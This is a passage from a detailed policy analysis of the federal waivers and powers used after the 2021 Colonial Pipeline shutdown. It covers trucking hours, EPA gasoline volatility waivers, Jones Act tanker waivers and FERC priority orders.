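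States have complained that 14 days is too short, because they must request an extension before they know how long an emergency will last. In January 2026, FMCSA proposed a return to 30 days, with the relief still covering only the hours limits. Its notice (Federal Register, 2026) mentions the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge and that autumn's hurricanes in North Carolina as emergencies that outlasted the limit. As of 13 August 2026, the regulation still gave 14 days (eCFR, *Automatic relief from regulations*).

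FMCSA has a separate power to waive its rules without an emergency declaration, which it used in 2026 for supply shortages. The law sets a stricter test for these waivers, because the agency must find that safety is likely to be at least as good as it would be without them. FMCSA made that finding when it relaxed drivers' hours during a fertilizer shortage, although the waiver allowed 16 hours of driving a day and dropped the requirement for electronic logs.

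On 16 September 2026, the agency issued a 90-day waiver for gasoline and diesel. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US temporarily eases curb on working hours for fuel truck drivers* that drivers could work up to 16 hours in any 24, instead of the usual 14, if they took their required breaks. Companies with only a conditional safety rating could not use the waiver, and a driver who needed immediate rest could take ten hours off.

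These terms are stricter than those of May 2021, which set no daily maximum, but more generous than what the propane industry had sought a year earlier. Overdrive's *No winter-long HOS waiver for propane haulers* (2025) reports that FMCSA refused the industry's request to allow up to 12 hours of driving and 15 hours on duty a day each winter, with no weekly limits.

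## Relaxed gasoline standards: the three EPA waivers

Longer driving hours help only if drivers can find gasoline that stations may legally sell, and the rules on what stations may sell become stricter every May. On 11 May 2021, EPA relaxed those rules twice, in the morning for parts of three states and Washington, DC, and in the evening for 12 states and Washington. It issued a third waiver on 28 May, after the pipeline had returned to normal.

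### Summer gasoline and its boundaries

Gasoline vapour helps to form smog, and gasoline evaporates faster in warm weather. Regulators therefore limit its Reid vapor pressure (RVP), the pressure of the fuel's vapour at 100 degrees Fahrenheit, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). Fuel with a higher RVP evaporates more readily. EPRINC's primer *Gasoline Blending* (2024) puts the usual range for gasoline at 8 to 14 psi.

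Winter gasoline has a high RVP because a cold engine needs fuel that vaporises easily. In summer, it can clog a car's fuel lines with vapour, and more of it escapes into the air. Much of the difference between winter and summer gasoline is butane, which is cheap, high-octane and very volatile. According to RBN Energy's *Wasting Away Again in Butane-Blendingville*, blenders can profit from adding as much butane as the limits allow in colder months but must keep it to a minimum in warmer ones. Summer ingredients cost more, and EPRINC estimates that the spring switch moves gasoline prices by 10 to 50 cents.

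The Clean Air Act sets a national summer limit of 9 psi on gasoline's vapor pressure. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), filed by the ethanol trade group Growth Energy, explains that the Act allows ethanol blends an extra 1 psi because ethanol makes gasoline more volatile. Almost all US gasoline contains ethanol, so the usual summer limit is 10 psi in practice.

Places with worse smog have lower limits on gasoline's vapor pressure. In 2016, for example, the limit was 7.8 psi in 13 counties around Atlanta and five around Nashville. Some urban areas must use reformulated gasoline, a cleaner blend with a summer limit of 7.4 psi in 2021, while other areas may sell conventional gasoline. Of the 12 states that EPA eventually covered, Delaware, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia had areas that required reformulated gasoline, as did Washington, D.C. The Carolinas, Georgia and Tennessee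 used conventional gasoline throughout.

These boundaries can keep fuel from areas that need it. A station in Washington cannot normally sell conventional gasoline in summer, even if its usual terminal has run out of reformulated gasoline and one in rural Virginia has plenty of conventional. Suppliers must also keep the two blends apart, so a terminal cannot top up a half-empty reformulated tank with conventional gasoline. The summer limits had applied to refiners, terminals and carriers since 1 May, six days before the attack, so any winter gasoline still in their tanks no longer met the standard.

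### The legal tests

EPA may suspend these rules under section 211(c)(4)(C) of the Clean Air Act, which EPA's *Introduction to Federal Fuel Waivers* reproduces. Clause (ii) requires the administrator to make three findings, with the energy secretary's agreement:

- "Extreme and unusual" supply circumstances in a state or region prevent consumers from getting an adequate supply of the required fuel.
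- The cause is a natural disaster, an act of God, an equipment failure at a pipeline or refinery, or another event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. A lack of prudent planning by the fuel's suppliers does not count.
- A waiver is in the public interest, for example because suppliers cannot make up a temporary shortfall in any other way.

Clause (iii) also limits a waiver to the smallest area necessary and to no more than 20 days. The waiver must apply to everyone who distributes motor fuel, so EPA cannot use it to favour one supplier. It must also give wholesalers and retailers time to use up their stocks after it ends. According to EPA, isolated station outages generally do not qualify for a waiver, and high fuel prices are not grounds for one.

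The statute does not mention cyberattacks, so EPA relied on its wording on other unforeseeable events. In the first letter, EPA Administrator Michael Regan found that the attack "could not reasonably have been foreseen" and that poor planning by suppliers had not caused the shortage. The statutory wording is "foreseen or prevented", but Regan did not address prevention. Nobody was likely to establish within four days whether Colonial could have stopped the attackers. The planning test concerns the fuel's suppliers, and Colonial owned none of the fuel it carried, so EPA could act without judging Colonial's security. That was a practical way to apply the law in an emergency, but the waiver is not evidence that the attack was unavoidable.

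The limits on area and duration proved flexible. Before 8 a.m. on 11 May, Regan certified that parts of three states and Washington were the smallest area necessary, but by that night he had extended the relief to 12 states. The 20-day limit applies to each waiver, not the whole emergency. Regan said at the 12 May briefing that EPA could extend the relief or issue a new waiver when the 20 days ran out (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Secretary of Transportation Pete Buttigieg*, 2021). The agency has since issued consecutive waivers to cover whole summers, including its national gasoline waivers in 2026.

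EPA had waived fuel standards after earlier leaks on Colonial's system, so officials in 2021 had previous letters to work from. EPA's *June 2007 Fuel Waiver Concerning North Carolina* (2007) followed one such leak and lasted until 11 June. When another leak closed Line 1 in September 2016, the agency lifted the 7.8 psi limit around Atlanta and Nashville, and two days later it relaxed the reformulated gasoline rules in 11 states and Washington, D.C., according to EPA's *Fuel Waivers*, its list of waivers since 2005.

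### What each letter allowed

| | First waiver | Second waiver | Third waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 11 May, morning | 11 May, evening | 28 May |
| Last day | 18 May | 31 May | 6 June |
| Area | Reformulated areas of Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Washington, DC | 12 states, including only part of Florida, and Washington, DC | The same 12 states and Washington, DC |
| Gasoline allowed | Conventional summer gasoline in the reformulated areas | Summer or winter gasoline | Summer or winter gasoline |
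| Highest RVP with ethanol | 10 psi | 13.5 psi | 13.5 psi |
| Mixing of conventional and reformulated | Not included | Allowed | Allowed |

According to EPA's announcement, the first waiver only allowed suppliers to bring conventional summer gasoline into places that normally required the cleaner blend, and it ran until 18 May. It did not help the Carolinas or Georgia, which were among the worst-affected places, because stations there already sold conventional gasoline.

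The second waiver added Alabama, Delaware, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, the Carolinas, Tennessee and part of Florida, according to EPA (2021). It also relaxed the limits on conventional gasoline, which made it useful in the South. S&P Global's *US EPA expands emergency fuel waiver to 12 states* (2021) reported that suppliers could sell summer or winter gasoline up to 13.5 psi and could mix the two blends anywhere along the supply chain. A terminal with some conventional gasoline and room in its reformulated tank no longer had to keep the two fuels separate.

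The third waiver replaced both earlier ones and kept the terms of the second. It covered 37 counties in northern Florida and all of the other 11 states. It did not lift state or local fuel rules, which state and local authorities had to address themselves. Where a state's fuel rule is part of its federally enforceable clean-air plan, suppliers need a waiver from both EPA and the state.

### How far butane could stretch the supply

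Regan told reporters on 12 May that suppliers could increase the gasoline supply by up to 5 per cent by blending butane into existing stocks. Readers can check this figure with a standard blending formula.

The RVP of a mixture is not a simple average of its ingredients. Jechura (2019), in *Product Blending & Optimization Considerations*, teaching material from the Colorado School of Mines, gives a common rule: raise each ingredient's RVP to the power of 1.25, average the results by volume, and convert the answer back. Suppose a terminal has conventional summer gasoline at the 10 psi ceiling and adds butane, which has an RVP of about 52 psi. If *v* is butane's share of the final mixture, the mixture reaches 13.5 psi when:

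52^1.25 × *v* + 10^1.25 × (1 − *v*) = 13.5^1.25

139.6*v* + 17.8(1 − *v*) = 25.9

This makes *v* about 0.066, so butane makes up 6.6 per cent of the mixture. A terminal that began with a million gallons would add about 71,000 gallons of butane. That is 7 per cent more gasoline, or almost eight tanker loads.

The answer depends on the blending rule. Oil & Gas Journal's *Aromatics increase rvp blending value* gives the usual exponent as 1.5 and reports that butane's effective RVP in a blend ranges from 54 to 66 psi, depending on the gasoline it is mixed with. An older EPA method for correcting test samples averages RVP by volume, with butane at 51.6 psi.

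| Method | Butane in the final mixture | Extra gasoline |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 1.5, butane at 52 psi | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Simple average, butane at 66 psi | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Power of 1.25, butane at 52 psi | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Simple average, butane at 51.6 psi | 8.4% | 9.2% |

The highest figure is the least reliable, because EPA warns that simple averaging does not work for fuels containing ethanol. Regan's figure looks realistic and slightly cautious. By Jechura's rule, adding 5 per cent butane would bring the gasoline to about 12.5 psi, 1 psi below the limit. A blender would want some margin, since gasoline over the limit is illegal to sell even under the waiver.

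The butane option was mainly for conventional gasoline. EPA's first letter explicitly kept the ban on adding butane to summer reformulated gasoline, and the third does not list that ban among the rules it waives.

Even adding the full 5 per cent of butane to all the gasoline that the Lower Atlantic states held before the attack would have produced only about 1.2 million more barrels, less than half a day of Colonial's normal flow of all fuels. Terminals also needed a supply of butane and the equipment to blend it. One reader of RBN Energy's article pointed out that butane can only go into a tank that already holds a good deal of gasoline, so it could not help terminals that had run dry.

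### Why the fuel had to be close already

A gasoline waiver works best when one blend runs short but another is available nearby. In May 2022, for example, a unit failed at a refinery in Tyler, Texas, and EPA lifted the 7.8 psi volatility limit in certain Texas counties so that suppliers could use more volatile gasoline that was legal elsewhere in the region. The Colonial shutdown was harder to relieve this way because the pipeline served both conventional and reformulated areas, so an area short of reformulated gasoline might find its neighbours short of conventional gasoline too.

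The chances were better farther north, where some refineries and ports did not depend on Colonial. In the Carolinas and Georgia, the second waiver offered only butane and whatever winter gasoline was left. Regan said only that such gasoline "may exist in the region". There was probably not much, since terminals had been preparing for the 1 May deadline before anyone knew of the attack.

The waivers could also save time on deliveries. If a driver serving a reformulated area could load at the nearest terminal that had any gasoline, the trip might be an hour or two shorter, and the driver could deliver more loads in the longer working day that FMCSA had allowed. This gain is hard to estimate without knowing which terminals had fuel. According to S&P Global, the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected that letting foreign tankers carry fuel between US ports could affect markets more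 than the gasoline waivers, though it would be politically harder. Regan said on 12 May that the waivers were working, but the second was then less than a day old.

### The cost to air quality

The limits that EPA lifted exist to protect people's lungs. Gasoline vapour contains volatile organic compounds, which react in sunlight to form ozone. The Hill's *EPA waives air quality gasoline regulation in 3 states, DC*, a report on the first waiver, noted that ozone is a key component of smog and that researchers have linked ozone exposure to asthma attacks. EPA accepts that allowing more volatile gasoline may increase emissions of these compounds. The agency had required cleaner gasoline in the reformulated-gasoline areas affected.

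Regan replied that the waivers were limited in area and duration, and that EPA did not anticipate air-quality problems from them. He gave no estimate of the extra emissions. Twelve states is a large area, and the 13.5 psi ceiling was well above the summer limits, but the waivers did not require anyone to sell gasoline that volatile. Little winter gasoline was left and there was limited scope for adding butane, so the average RVP of the gasoline people bought probably rose much less than the limit did. The shortage may also have reduced emissions by keeping some cars off the road.

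The first two waivers also ended before EPA's high-ozone season, which runs from 1 June to 15 September, though the second ended only the day before. The third ran six days into the season, and stations could keep selling their remaining stock after that. The air-quality case against the third waiver was therefore stronger than the case against the first two, although by then suppliers had less reason to use it.

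### The ethanol producers' offer

The ethanol industry proposed another way to stretch the gasoline supply. *E15 can help alleviate fuel shortages from pipeline shutdown* (Krueger, 2021) describes letters from two trade groups asking EPA to make it easier to sell E15, gasoline with 15 per cent ethanol instead of the usual 10 per cent.

Geoff Cooper of the Renewable Fuels Association asked EPA to suspend its fuel-survey rules and some of its requirements for retailers. He also wanted the agency to adopt the changes it had proposed in January to the rules for underground storage tanks. Cooper argued that many stations could then start selling E15 immediately. Growth Energy wanted E15 at every terminal in the affected areas and fewer precautions against misfuelling, which means putting E15 into an engine not approved for it. It also wanted EPA to lift rules that included a restriction on selling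 E15 through the same hose as ordinary gasoline.

A gallon of petroleum gasoline makes 1.11 gallons of the ordinary blend or 1.18 gallons of E15, so a complete switch to E15 would stretch the same petroleum by about 6 per cent. This is close to the gain from butane, although drivers would get slightly fewer miles from each gallon of E15. Raising ethanol's share of East Coast gasoline by five percentage points would take about 160,000 b/d more ethanol, and Cooper said that at least 180,000 b/d of ethanol capacity was idle. Ethanol also had the advantage of not depending on Colonial, since it mostly travels by rail from the Midwest.

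The main weakness of the ethanol industry's proposal was the time it would have taken. Producers would have had to restart idle plants and ship the ethanol east, and stations would have had to make sure their tanks and pumps could handle it. Colonial began its restart the day after the industry presented the proposal, which would have made more sense in a shutdown lasting several weeks. The industry also had a commercial interest in the changes and had wanted some of them before the attack. EPA's gasoline waivers covered RVP and the mixing of blends but did not change the E15 rules.

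EPA later used its waiver power to keep E15 on sale in summer. It lists seven E15 waivers for each summer from 2022 to 2025. Most lasted about 20 days, and each began as the previous one ended. These routine waivers are hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement of an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The Colonial waivers fit the statute much better, because EPA issued them in response to a sudden loss of supply and they ended within a month.

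### Relief after the restart

The need for the third waiver is less obvious. EPA gave no separate reason for issuing it after the pipeline restarted, but there were at least two plausible reasons.

East Coast stocks were still unusually low for the season, and the second waiver was due to expire on 31 May, Memorial Day, at the end of a busy weekend for driving. EPA may have wanted to avoid tightening the rules just as stations needed to refill their tanks.

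Gasoline already in the pipeline may have been the other reason. At the usual speed, a batch that left Texas on 14 May would have reached New Jersey between 1 and 4 June, and terminals a little further south shortly before. If a shipper had sent high-RVP gasoline while the second waiver was in force, some of it could have arrived after the waiver expired. The period for using up old stock might not have helped, because it was meant for fuel that wholesalers and retailers already had in their tanks. An extra week would have allowed late deliveries. This explanation depends on shippers having sent such gasoline, and EPA did not say that they had.

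The third waiver lasted ten days, half the legal maximum, which suggests that EPA was easing the market back to the normal rules and did not expect another shortage. From 7 June, suppliers could no longer put gasoline that broke the summer limits into terminal tanks serving the 12 states and Washington, but terminals and stations could still sell what they had left.

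## Foreign tankers between US ports: the Jones Act waivers

The trucking and gasoline waivers helped suppliers make better use of fuel already in or near the region, and tankers could bring in more. Fuel was piling up at Gulf Coast refineries that could not ship it by pipeline. Foreign tankers were available to carry it, but the Jones Act barred them from taking it to the East Coast unless the Department of Homeland Security granted a waiver. The department granted two waivers, each for one cargo, and both cargoes arrived after the pipeline had returned to normal flow.

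### The law and its two exceptions

The Jones Act, part of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, reserves cargo between US ports for ships built, owned and crewed in the United States. A foreign tanker may load gasoline in Texas for export or bring European gasoline to New York, but it may not carry Texas gasoline to New York. According to the Maritime Administration's *Domestic Shipping*, the rule also covers cargo that travels via a foreign port, so a company cannot avoid it by routing the cargo through Canada.

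Few tankers qualify to carry fuel between US ports under the Jones Act. Fabian and Dlouhy (2021), in *White House Open to Use of Foreign Ships to Ease Fuel Crunch*, put the US fleet at nearly 60 ocean-going tankers. Some carried chemicals or served Alaska and the West Coast, leaving about 44 that might have helped, and many of those were already under contract.

The government can waive the Jones Act only for the sake of national defense. *What It Takes to Waive the Jones Act* (2021), a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn, traces that test to an order President Franklin Roosevelt issued a few days after Pearl Harbor. Officials have refused waivers to companies that faced spoiling cargo, prohibitive costs or unexpected ship repairs. They have granted waivers after hurricanes, including Katrina, Sandy and Harvey, mostly for petroleum products.

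The US Code's *Waiver of navigation and vessel-inspection laws* (2021) sets out two routes to a waiver, in section 501 of Title 46. These were the terms in May 2021:

| | Military route, 501(a) | Civilian route, 501(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security must grant what the Defense Secretary requests | Homeland Security may grant or refuse |
| Test | National defense, and an immediate adverse effect on military operations | Necessary in the interest of national defense |
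| US ships | The Defense Secretary confirms to Congress that there are too few | The Maritime Administration must first find that none are available to meet the defense need |
| Time limit | None stated | 10 days, renewable up to 45 days for one set of events |

Congress had tightened these terms on 1 January 2021, when it passed the annual defense bill over President Trump's veto. Until then, the Defense Secretary could request a waiver for any national-defense reason, and the Trump administration had used that route after Hurricanes Harvey and Maria. The new law added the condition about military operations. It also put time limits on the civilian route and required shipowners or operators to report on each voyage under a waiver. Congress had already made the Maritime Administration's search for US ships a condition of the civilian route in 2008.

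The US barge and towing industry welcomed the changes, according to Professional Mariner's *AWO applauds Jones Act provision, other items in new defense bill*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Jones Act, warned that they cast serious doubt on waivers after disasters. The warning was fair for the military route, because a gasoline shortage has no obvious immediate effect on military operations. But the civilian route kept the old test, which Homeland Security used for both Colonial waivers.

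### From survey to decision

Asked on 10 May about waiving the Jones Act, Psaki said officials did not see a supply issue. The next day, the Maritime Administration began asking US tanker owners which ships were free and requested answers the same day. Argus Media reported that Mayorkas promised "lightning speed". The Maritime Administration finished the survey that day but did not publish the results, according to Dlouhy (2021), in *Valero Secures Biden's First Jones Act Waiver for Foreign Tanker*.

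*Hacking the Jones Act*, by the maritime lawyer Gardner (2021), gives the fullest account of the next steps. A company applies to US Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, and describes the cargo, the ports and the dates. The application form had no question about how the shipment would serve national defense. The Maritime Administration decides whether US ships could carry the cargo, and the Homeland Security Secretary then grants or refuses the waiver. For the Colonial requests, the Maritime Administration issued each finding the same day Secretary Mayorkas approved the waiver.

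Before the administration had decided on a waiver, Argus Media's *US fuel shortages add pressure to waive Jones Act* reported that traders had booked at least two foreign tankers to load on the Gulf Coast, with the option of unloading on the Atlantic coast. The bookings were legal because the ships could take the fuel abroad if no waiver came. The refiners' trade group was meanwhile urging the administration to waive the Act.

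### Eight cargoes requested, one approved

A month later, Argus Media obtained two of Mayorkas's letters under the Freedom of Information Act, which revealed the reasons for the decisions. *US denied some Jones Act waivers in May* (2021) reports that one company had asked to ship eight cargoes. Homeland Security withheld the company's name, but shipping sources identified it as Valero, a Texas refiner, and the Maritime Administration's list of voyages shows Valero as the shipper.

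Each cargo was about 300,000 barrels, according to Gardner. Valero planned to load them between 11 and 19 May at Corpus Christi, Texas, and St. Charles, Louisiana, and deliver them to Stapleton, New York, some via Montreal. The Maritime Administration later amended its letter to clarify that the Montreal cargoes would end up in the United States, which is why they needed a waiver.

On 12 May Mayorkas approved one cargo, which he called "urgently needed", and refused the other seven, saying US ships could carry them in the near term. On 14 May he also justified one of the refusals by saying that the ship would not arrive until 1 June and that Colonial's restart had "significantly changed the longer-term outlook".

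Mayorkas approved a single cargo for Citgo, another refiner, on 13 May. Citgo could ship up to 300,000 barrels from Lake Charles, Louisiana, to Linden, New Jersey: 160,000 of jet fuel, 125,000 of gasoline and 15,000 of diesel. *Second Jones Act Waiver Granted to Citgo After Colonial Outage* (Sanicola and Heavey, 2021) cites two sources who gave a lower total of about 200,000 barrels. Argus Media later reported that Citgo's tanker, the *Forres Park*, had delivered diesel. Either Citgo changed the cargo or the report was imprecise. The Maritime Administration's list does not show which, because it leaves the cargo description blank.

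Marathon Petroleum also asked for a waiver, according to *Jones Act Waiver Granted to Valero After Colonial Shutdown* (Sanicola and Renshaw, 2021), but there is no sign that it received one. Demand for waivers fell quickly after the restart. On 13 May S&P Global reported that companies were dropping provisional bookings of foreign ships and no longer seeking waivers.

### A few hours of pipeline flow

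To convert a cargo into hours of pipeline flow, divide it by Colonial's 2.5 million b/d and multiply by 24.

| Cargo | Barrels | Hours of normal flow |
|---|---|---|
| Citgo's cargo, lower estimate | 200,000 | 1.9 |
| Typical tanker cargo | 300,000 | 2.9 |
| *Forres Park*, full | 325,000 | 3.1 |
| Both approved cargoes, at 300,000 each | 600,000 | 5.8 |
| All eight cargoes that Valero requested | 2,400,000 | 23 |

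Colonial had run well below capacity over the previous year, according to Argus Media's *US issues second Jones Act shipping waiver*, so these figures slightly understate what a tanker could replace. If the real flow was, for example, 2 million b/d, a typical cargo would replace 3.6 hours of it. Even so, the two approved cargoes were only about 4 per cent of what the pipeline would have carried at full flow in five and a half days. If Mayorkas had approved all eight of Valero's cargoes, they would have replaced less than a day of full flow.

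Replacing the pipeline with tankers would also have been difficult in a longer shutdown. Matching its full flow would take more than eight cargoes a day. The trip from Houston to New York takes six days at 13 knots, according to S&P Global. With a day to load and a day to unload, a round trip takes about two weeks, so a continuous service would need about 117 tankers. The 44 US tankers in the area would not have been enough, even if all of them had been taken off other work. The case for using foreign ships would therefore have been much stronger in a shutdown lasting weeks.

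In May 2021 the voyage alone took longer than the outage. A tanker that began loading the moment Colonial shut the pipeline would have reached New York on 14 May, after the restart. The Maritime Administration's list gives the dates on which the two foreign ships loaded and unloaded:

| | Valero | Citgo |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | *Nave Titan* | *Forres Park* |
| Loaded | 11 May, St. Charles | 13 May, Lake Charles |
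| Waiver approved | 12 May | 13 May |
| Unloaded | 21 May, Stapleton | 28 May, Linden |
| Days after the restart began | 9 | 16 |
| Days after normal flow returned | 4 | 11 |

Valero could load before it had a waiver because it had chartered a tanker on the day of the shutdown to store fuel. Citgo's cargo was due on 20 or 21 May but arrived a week late, only four days before the date Mayorkas had considered too late for one of Valero's cargoes. The law limited waivers to ten days, so Homeland Security presumably either extended Citgo's waiver or applied the limit to the ship's departure rather than its arrival.

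The pipeline was already full of fuel when Colonial restarted it, so New York did not have to wait for gasoline newly pumped from Texas, which could take longer than a tanker to reach Linden. After the restart, the tankers could only help make up for the days when nothing had moved. Stocks had not yet recovered when the *Nave Titan* unloaded, which suggests that any gasoline on board was still useful, though no longer urgently needed.

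Both ships also went to New York Harbor, where the shortage was mildest. Fuel delivered there could have let shippers leave more of the pipeline's fuel in the Carolinas and Georgia, but the waivers did not require them to.

The prospect of waivers may have discouraged some imports. Lloyd's List reported in *Transatlantic product tanker rates retreat as Colonial Pipeline reopens* that companies had provisionally booked tankers to bring gasoline from north-west Europe, but that very few sailed once news of the waivers emerged. The pipeline's restart at almost the same time probably mattered more.

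### Whether US ships were available

A shipbroker told Argus Media that, since the pipeline closed, customers had booked every available US vessel on the Gulf Coast that could carry refined fuel. Michael Roberts, president of the American Maritime Partnership, a US shipping lobby group, agreed that fuel companies had "snapped up" nearly all the uncommitted tankers. But Roberts (2021) argued in *Jones Act Waivers Should be a Last Resort* that this did not justify a waiver. About fifty US tankers were already operating in the region, and the companies that controlled them could have sent some to the East Coast, but as far as Roberts knew, none had done so.

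Both accounts could be true, because a booked ship is available only to the company that booked it. If Valero or Citgo had a suitable US tanker under charter, its case for a waiver was weak. Roberts made this accusation in general terms in a letter to President Biden, which FreightWaves reported in *US maritime group fears waiver abuse by fuel shippers*. He wrote that some companies seeking waivers had US ships under contract or had provisionally chartered them earlier. He also claimed that customers had cancelled some US charters because they believed waivers would let them use foreign ships.

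Roberts did not name the companies, and he had an interest in the outcome as a senior vice-president of Crowley, which operates US tankers. Some of the bookings were not firm. In Argus Media's *Colonial outage spurs Jones Act bookings*, the tanker operator Overseas Shipholding Group said it had received more enquiries but no firm commitments.

Fuel companies did have a financial reason to hold out for a waiver. Fabian and Dlouhy reported that US tankers usually cost about $5 a barrel more to hire than foreign ones, or $1.5 million on a typical cargo. S&P Global's figures imply a much smaller saving. It put the gap in daily earnings at no more than about $20,000, which comes to $280,000 over a two-week round trip, or less than $1 a barrel. A trader might wait a day or two for a decision to save either amount.

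Some US tankers were also idle. Overseas Shipholding Group had said in April that owners had laid up a third of the US tanker and barge fleet because of weak demand during the pandemic, and at least five of its own tankers were still out of service. The Marine Engineers' Beneficial Association, a union of ships' officers, complained that nobody had brought idle tankers back before the government granted a waiver. Reactivating them was not a realistic response to a six-day outage, because owners wanted charters of at least three months first.

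The government's documents seem to conflict on whether US ships were available. On 12 May the Maritime Administration found that there were too few for Valero's eight cargoes. The same day, Mayorkas refused waivers for seven of them because US ships were available. Perhaps owners could offer some ships but not eight, or perhaps the Maritime Administration considered only the dates Valero had requested, while Mayorkas was willing to let a US ship load a few days later. The survey results might settle the question, but the Maritime Administration has not released them.

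Mayorkas's decision supports Roberts's claim that US ships could have carried most of the fuel, but refusing a waiver does not require a US ship to sail. If Roberts was right that no tanker changed course, the refusals protected US shipowners from foreign competition without bringing more fuel to the East Coast.

### The national-defense test

The legal objection came mainly from the law firm Winston & Strawn. A week after the waivers, it noted in its *Coastal Pipeline Jones Act Waiver Post-Mortem* (2021) that Homeland Security had not explained how the fuel shipments served national defense. The law requires a waiver to be "necessary" for that purpose, but the department's announcements described the waivers only as "in the interest of national defense". The Maritime Administration's letters did not identify a defense requirement either. Gardner made similar criticisms but is a partner at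 the same firm, so the two accounts are not independent.

In his letters, Mayorkas approved one of Valero's cargoes because it would relieve fuel shortages, and wrote that a cargo arriving on 1 June did "not support national defense needs" because the pipeline was running again. He seems to have treated a serious regional fuel shortage as a defense matter in itself. The released letter of 12 May is partly redacted, so he may have explained his reasoning more fully there. Both waivers covered jet fuel, which could have supported a military argument, but the department did not make one in its announcements.

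This broad reading had precedents. Colin Grabow, a Cato Institute analyst, told the Washington Examiner that earlier administrations had treated fuel shortages as a security threat after Hurricanes Sandy and Maria. He thought a foreign cyberattack on a pipeline would make the argument easier. Winston & Strawn agreed that the government had issued such waivers before, but pointed out that it had never explained the connection to security in those cases either.

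The firm's complaint about alternatives to a waiver is harder to answer. The law told the Maritime Administration to identify any steps that could make US ships available, and Gardner found none in the agency's letters. The agency could have considered bringing idle tankers back into service, if only to explain that this would take too long. Homeland Security also had to send Congress a notice explaining why each waiver was necessary, and Gardner suggested that these notices might contain the reasons missing from the letters.

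### Defenders and critics of the Act

The Act's defenders accepted some waivers. The American Maritime Partnership (2021) said on 12 May that it did not object to targeted waivers for a legitimate need, and the Seafarers International Union accepted waivers in genuine emergencies. Both groups feared that traders would use the crisis to replace US ships and crews with cheaper foreign ones.

By June, Roberts was arguing that the waivers had not brought "a drop of gasoline" to consumers any faster. The arrival dates largely support this for the worst days of the shortage, but not for the weeks of low stocks that followed. He also said that one foreign ship had headed towards Europe and then Canada before returning to the United States. The *Forres Park* is the more likely ship, because it took 15 days to make a trip of about a week, but the published list shows only where it loaded and unloaded.

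Grabow drew the opposite lesson in the Washington Examiner's *Recent pipeline problems further indict the Jones Act* (2021). He argued that the government should have waived the Act immediately and that Congress should then repeal or overhaul it, at a minimum by dropping the requirement that ships be built in the United States. He wrote that only 96 of the world's nearly 53,000 ocean-going ships could legally carry cargo between US ports, partly because US-built ships cost four to five times as much as foreign ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Cyberattack on Pipeline Shows How Jones Act Is Threat to National Security* asked why the government should restrict this trade at any other time if waiving the Act helps it in a crisis.

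An immediate waiver would have helped somewhat. A foreign tanker that loaded on 8 May could have reached New York around 15 May, six days before the *Nave Titan* unloaded and while many stations in the Southeast were still short of fuel. The analytics firm Vortexa counted about ten tankers that had recently left the Gulf Coast for the south and could in theory turn back, according to FreightWaves' *US considering foreign tankers to move domestic fuel supplies*. If each carried a typical cargo, together they held about as much fuel as the pipeline moved in 29 hours. Their owners would still have had to buy out the original customers or fail to deliver to them.

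A six-day outage is weak evidence for or against repealing the Jones Act. The case for repeal depends much more on the everyday cost of US shipping, and the case for keeping the Act depends much more on having ships and crews in wartime. Three days into the shutdown, Mercogliano (2021) took a middle position in *To Waive Or Not To Waive The Jones Act*. He wanted fuel companies to offer the work to US tankers first, with waivers for single foreign voyages if no US tankers were left, and he argued for reforming the Act, not repealing it. Homeland Security's decisions came close to his proposal, but the department had no way to make companies use the US ships.

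Congress has since made the civilian route harder to use. Ruge (2023), in *FY23 Defense Authorization Bill Makes Changes*, described the amendments as a way to give US ships an adequate chance to carry the cargo first. Under the current US Code, the president must now determine that a civilian waiver is necessary for national defense. The military route has neither that requirement nor the 45-day limit. Homeland Security used it for the far broader waiver of March 2026, which initially ran for 60 days (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, *Implementation of Jones Act Waiver Issued to the Department of War*, 2026).

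## Powers over the pipeline company, used and unused

Besides granting waivers to other companies, federal agencies had some powers over Colonial itself, but none clearly let them order the company to restart a pipeline that it had shut as a precaution. These were the main ones in May 2021:

| Power | Who could use it, and when | What it could require | Use during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Interstate Commerce Act, section 1(15)) | FERC, in an emergency needing immediate action | Carry some fuel, or serve some places, first | Held ready |
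| Corrective action order (49 U.S.C. 60112) | PHMSA, if a pipeline is or would be hazardous | Stop, restrict, inspect, test or repair the line | None |
| Security directive (49 U.S.C. 114(l)) | TSA, if transport security needs immediate action | Take security measures | None until 27 May |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president and certain departments, for national defense | Put some orders first; allocate services and facilities | None |

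### Priority orders

Interstate oil pipelines are common carriers, so they must carry fuel for any shipper that makes a reasonable request (FERC, 2022). When shippers ask for more space than a pipeline has, the company divides the space among them under a set policy, often based on past shipments. Section 1(15) lets FERC override that policy in an emergency and give "directions for preference or priority in transportation".

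On 11 May, the White House said FERC was ready to direct Colonial to serve the areas in greatest need if a company shipping fuel on the pipeline asked. FERC did not have to wait for a request, because the law lets it act on its own initiative, without notice or a hearing. Shippers knew where their fuel was, so they were well placed to judge whether an order would help, but they had little reason to request one for a region they did not serve.

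FERC first used this power in February 2014, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Uses Interstate Commerce Act Emergency Authority for First Time* (2014). The Midwest and Northeast were short of propane because farmers had used a lot of it to dry a late corn harvest just before a severe winter. The National Propane Gas Association's *Request for Emergency Relief and Expedited Consideration of Waiver of Proration Policy* (2014) asked FERC to make the pipeline company Enterprise TE carry up to 75,000 b/d of propane north from Texas in place of diluent, a light liquid that thins heavy Canadian crude oil. Enterprise's policy already let it change its allocations in an emergency, but the association said the company was hesitant to do so without an order.

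The association filed its request on 6 February, and FERC ordered a week of priority for propane the next day. FERC later told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that its staff had then held talks between the two sides. FERC's *Order Extending Priority Treatment* (2014) records that Enterprise accepted a second week and the association withdrew its request for an order lasting into March. Propane took two to three weeks to reach the northern terminals, so the first priority shipments would have arrived around the time the order expired, or later.

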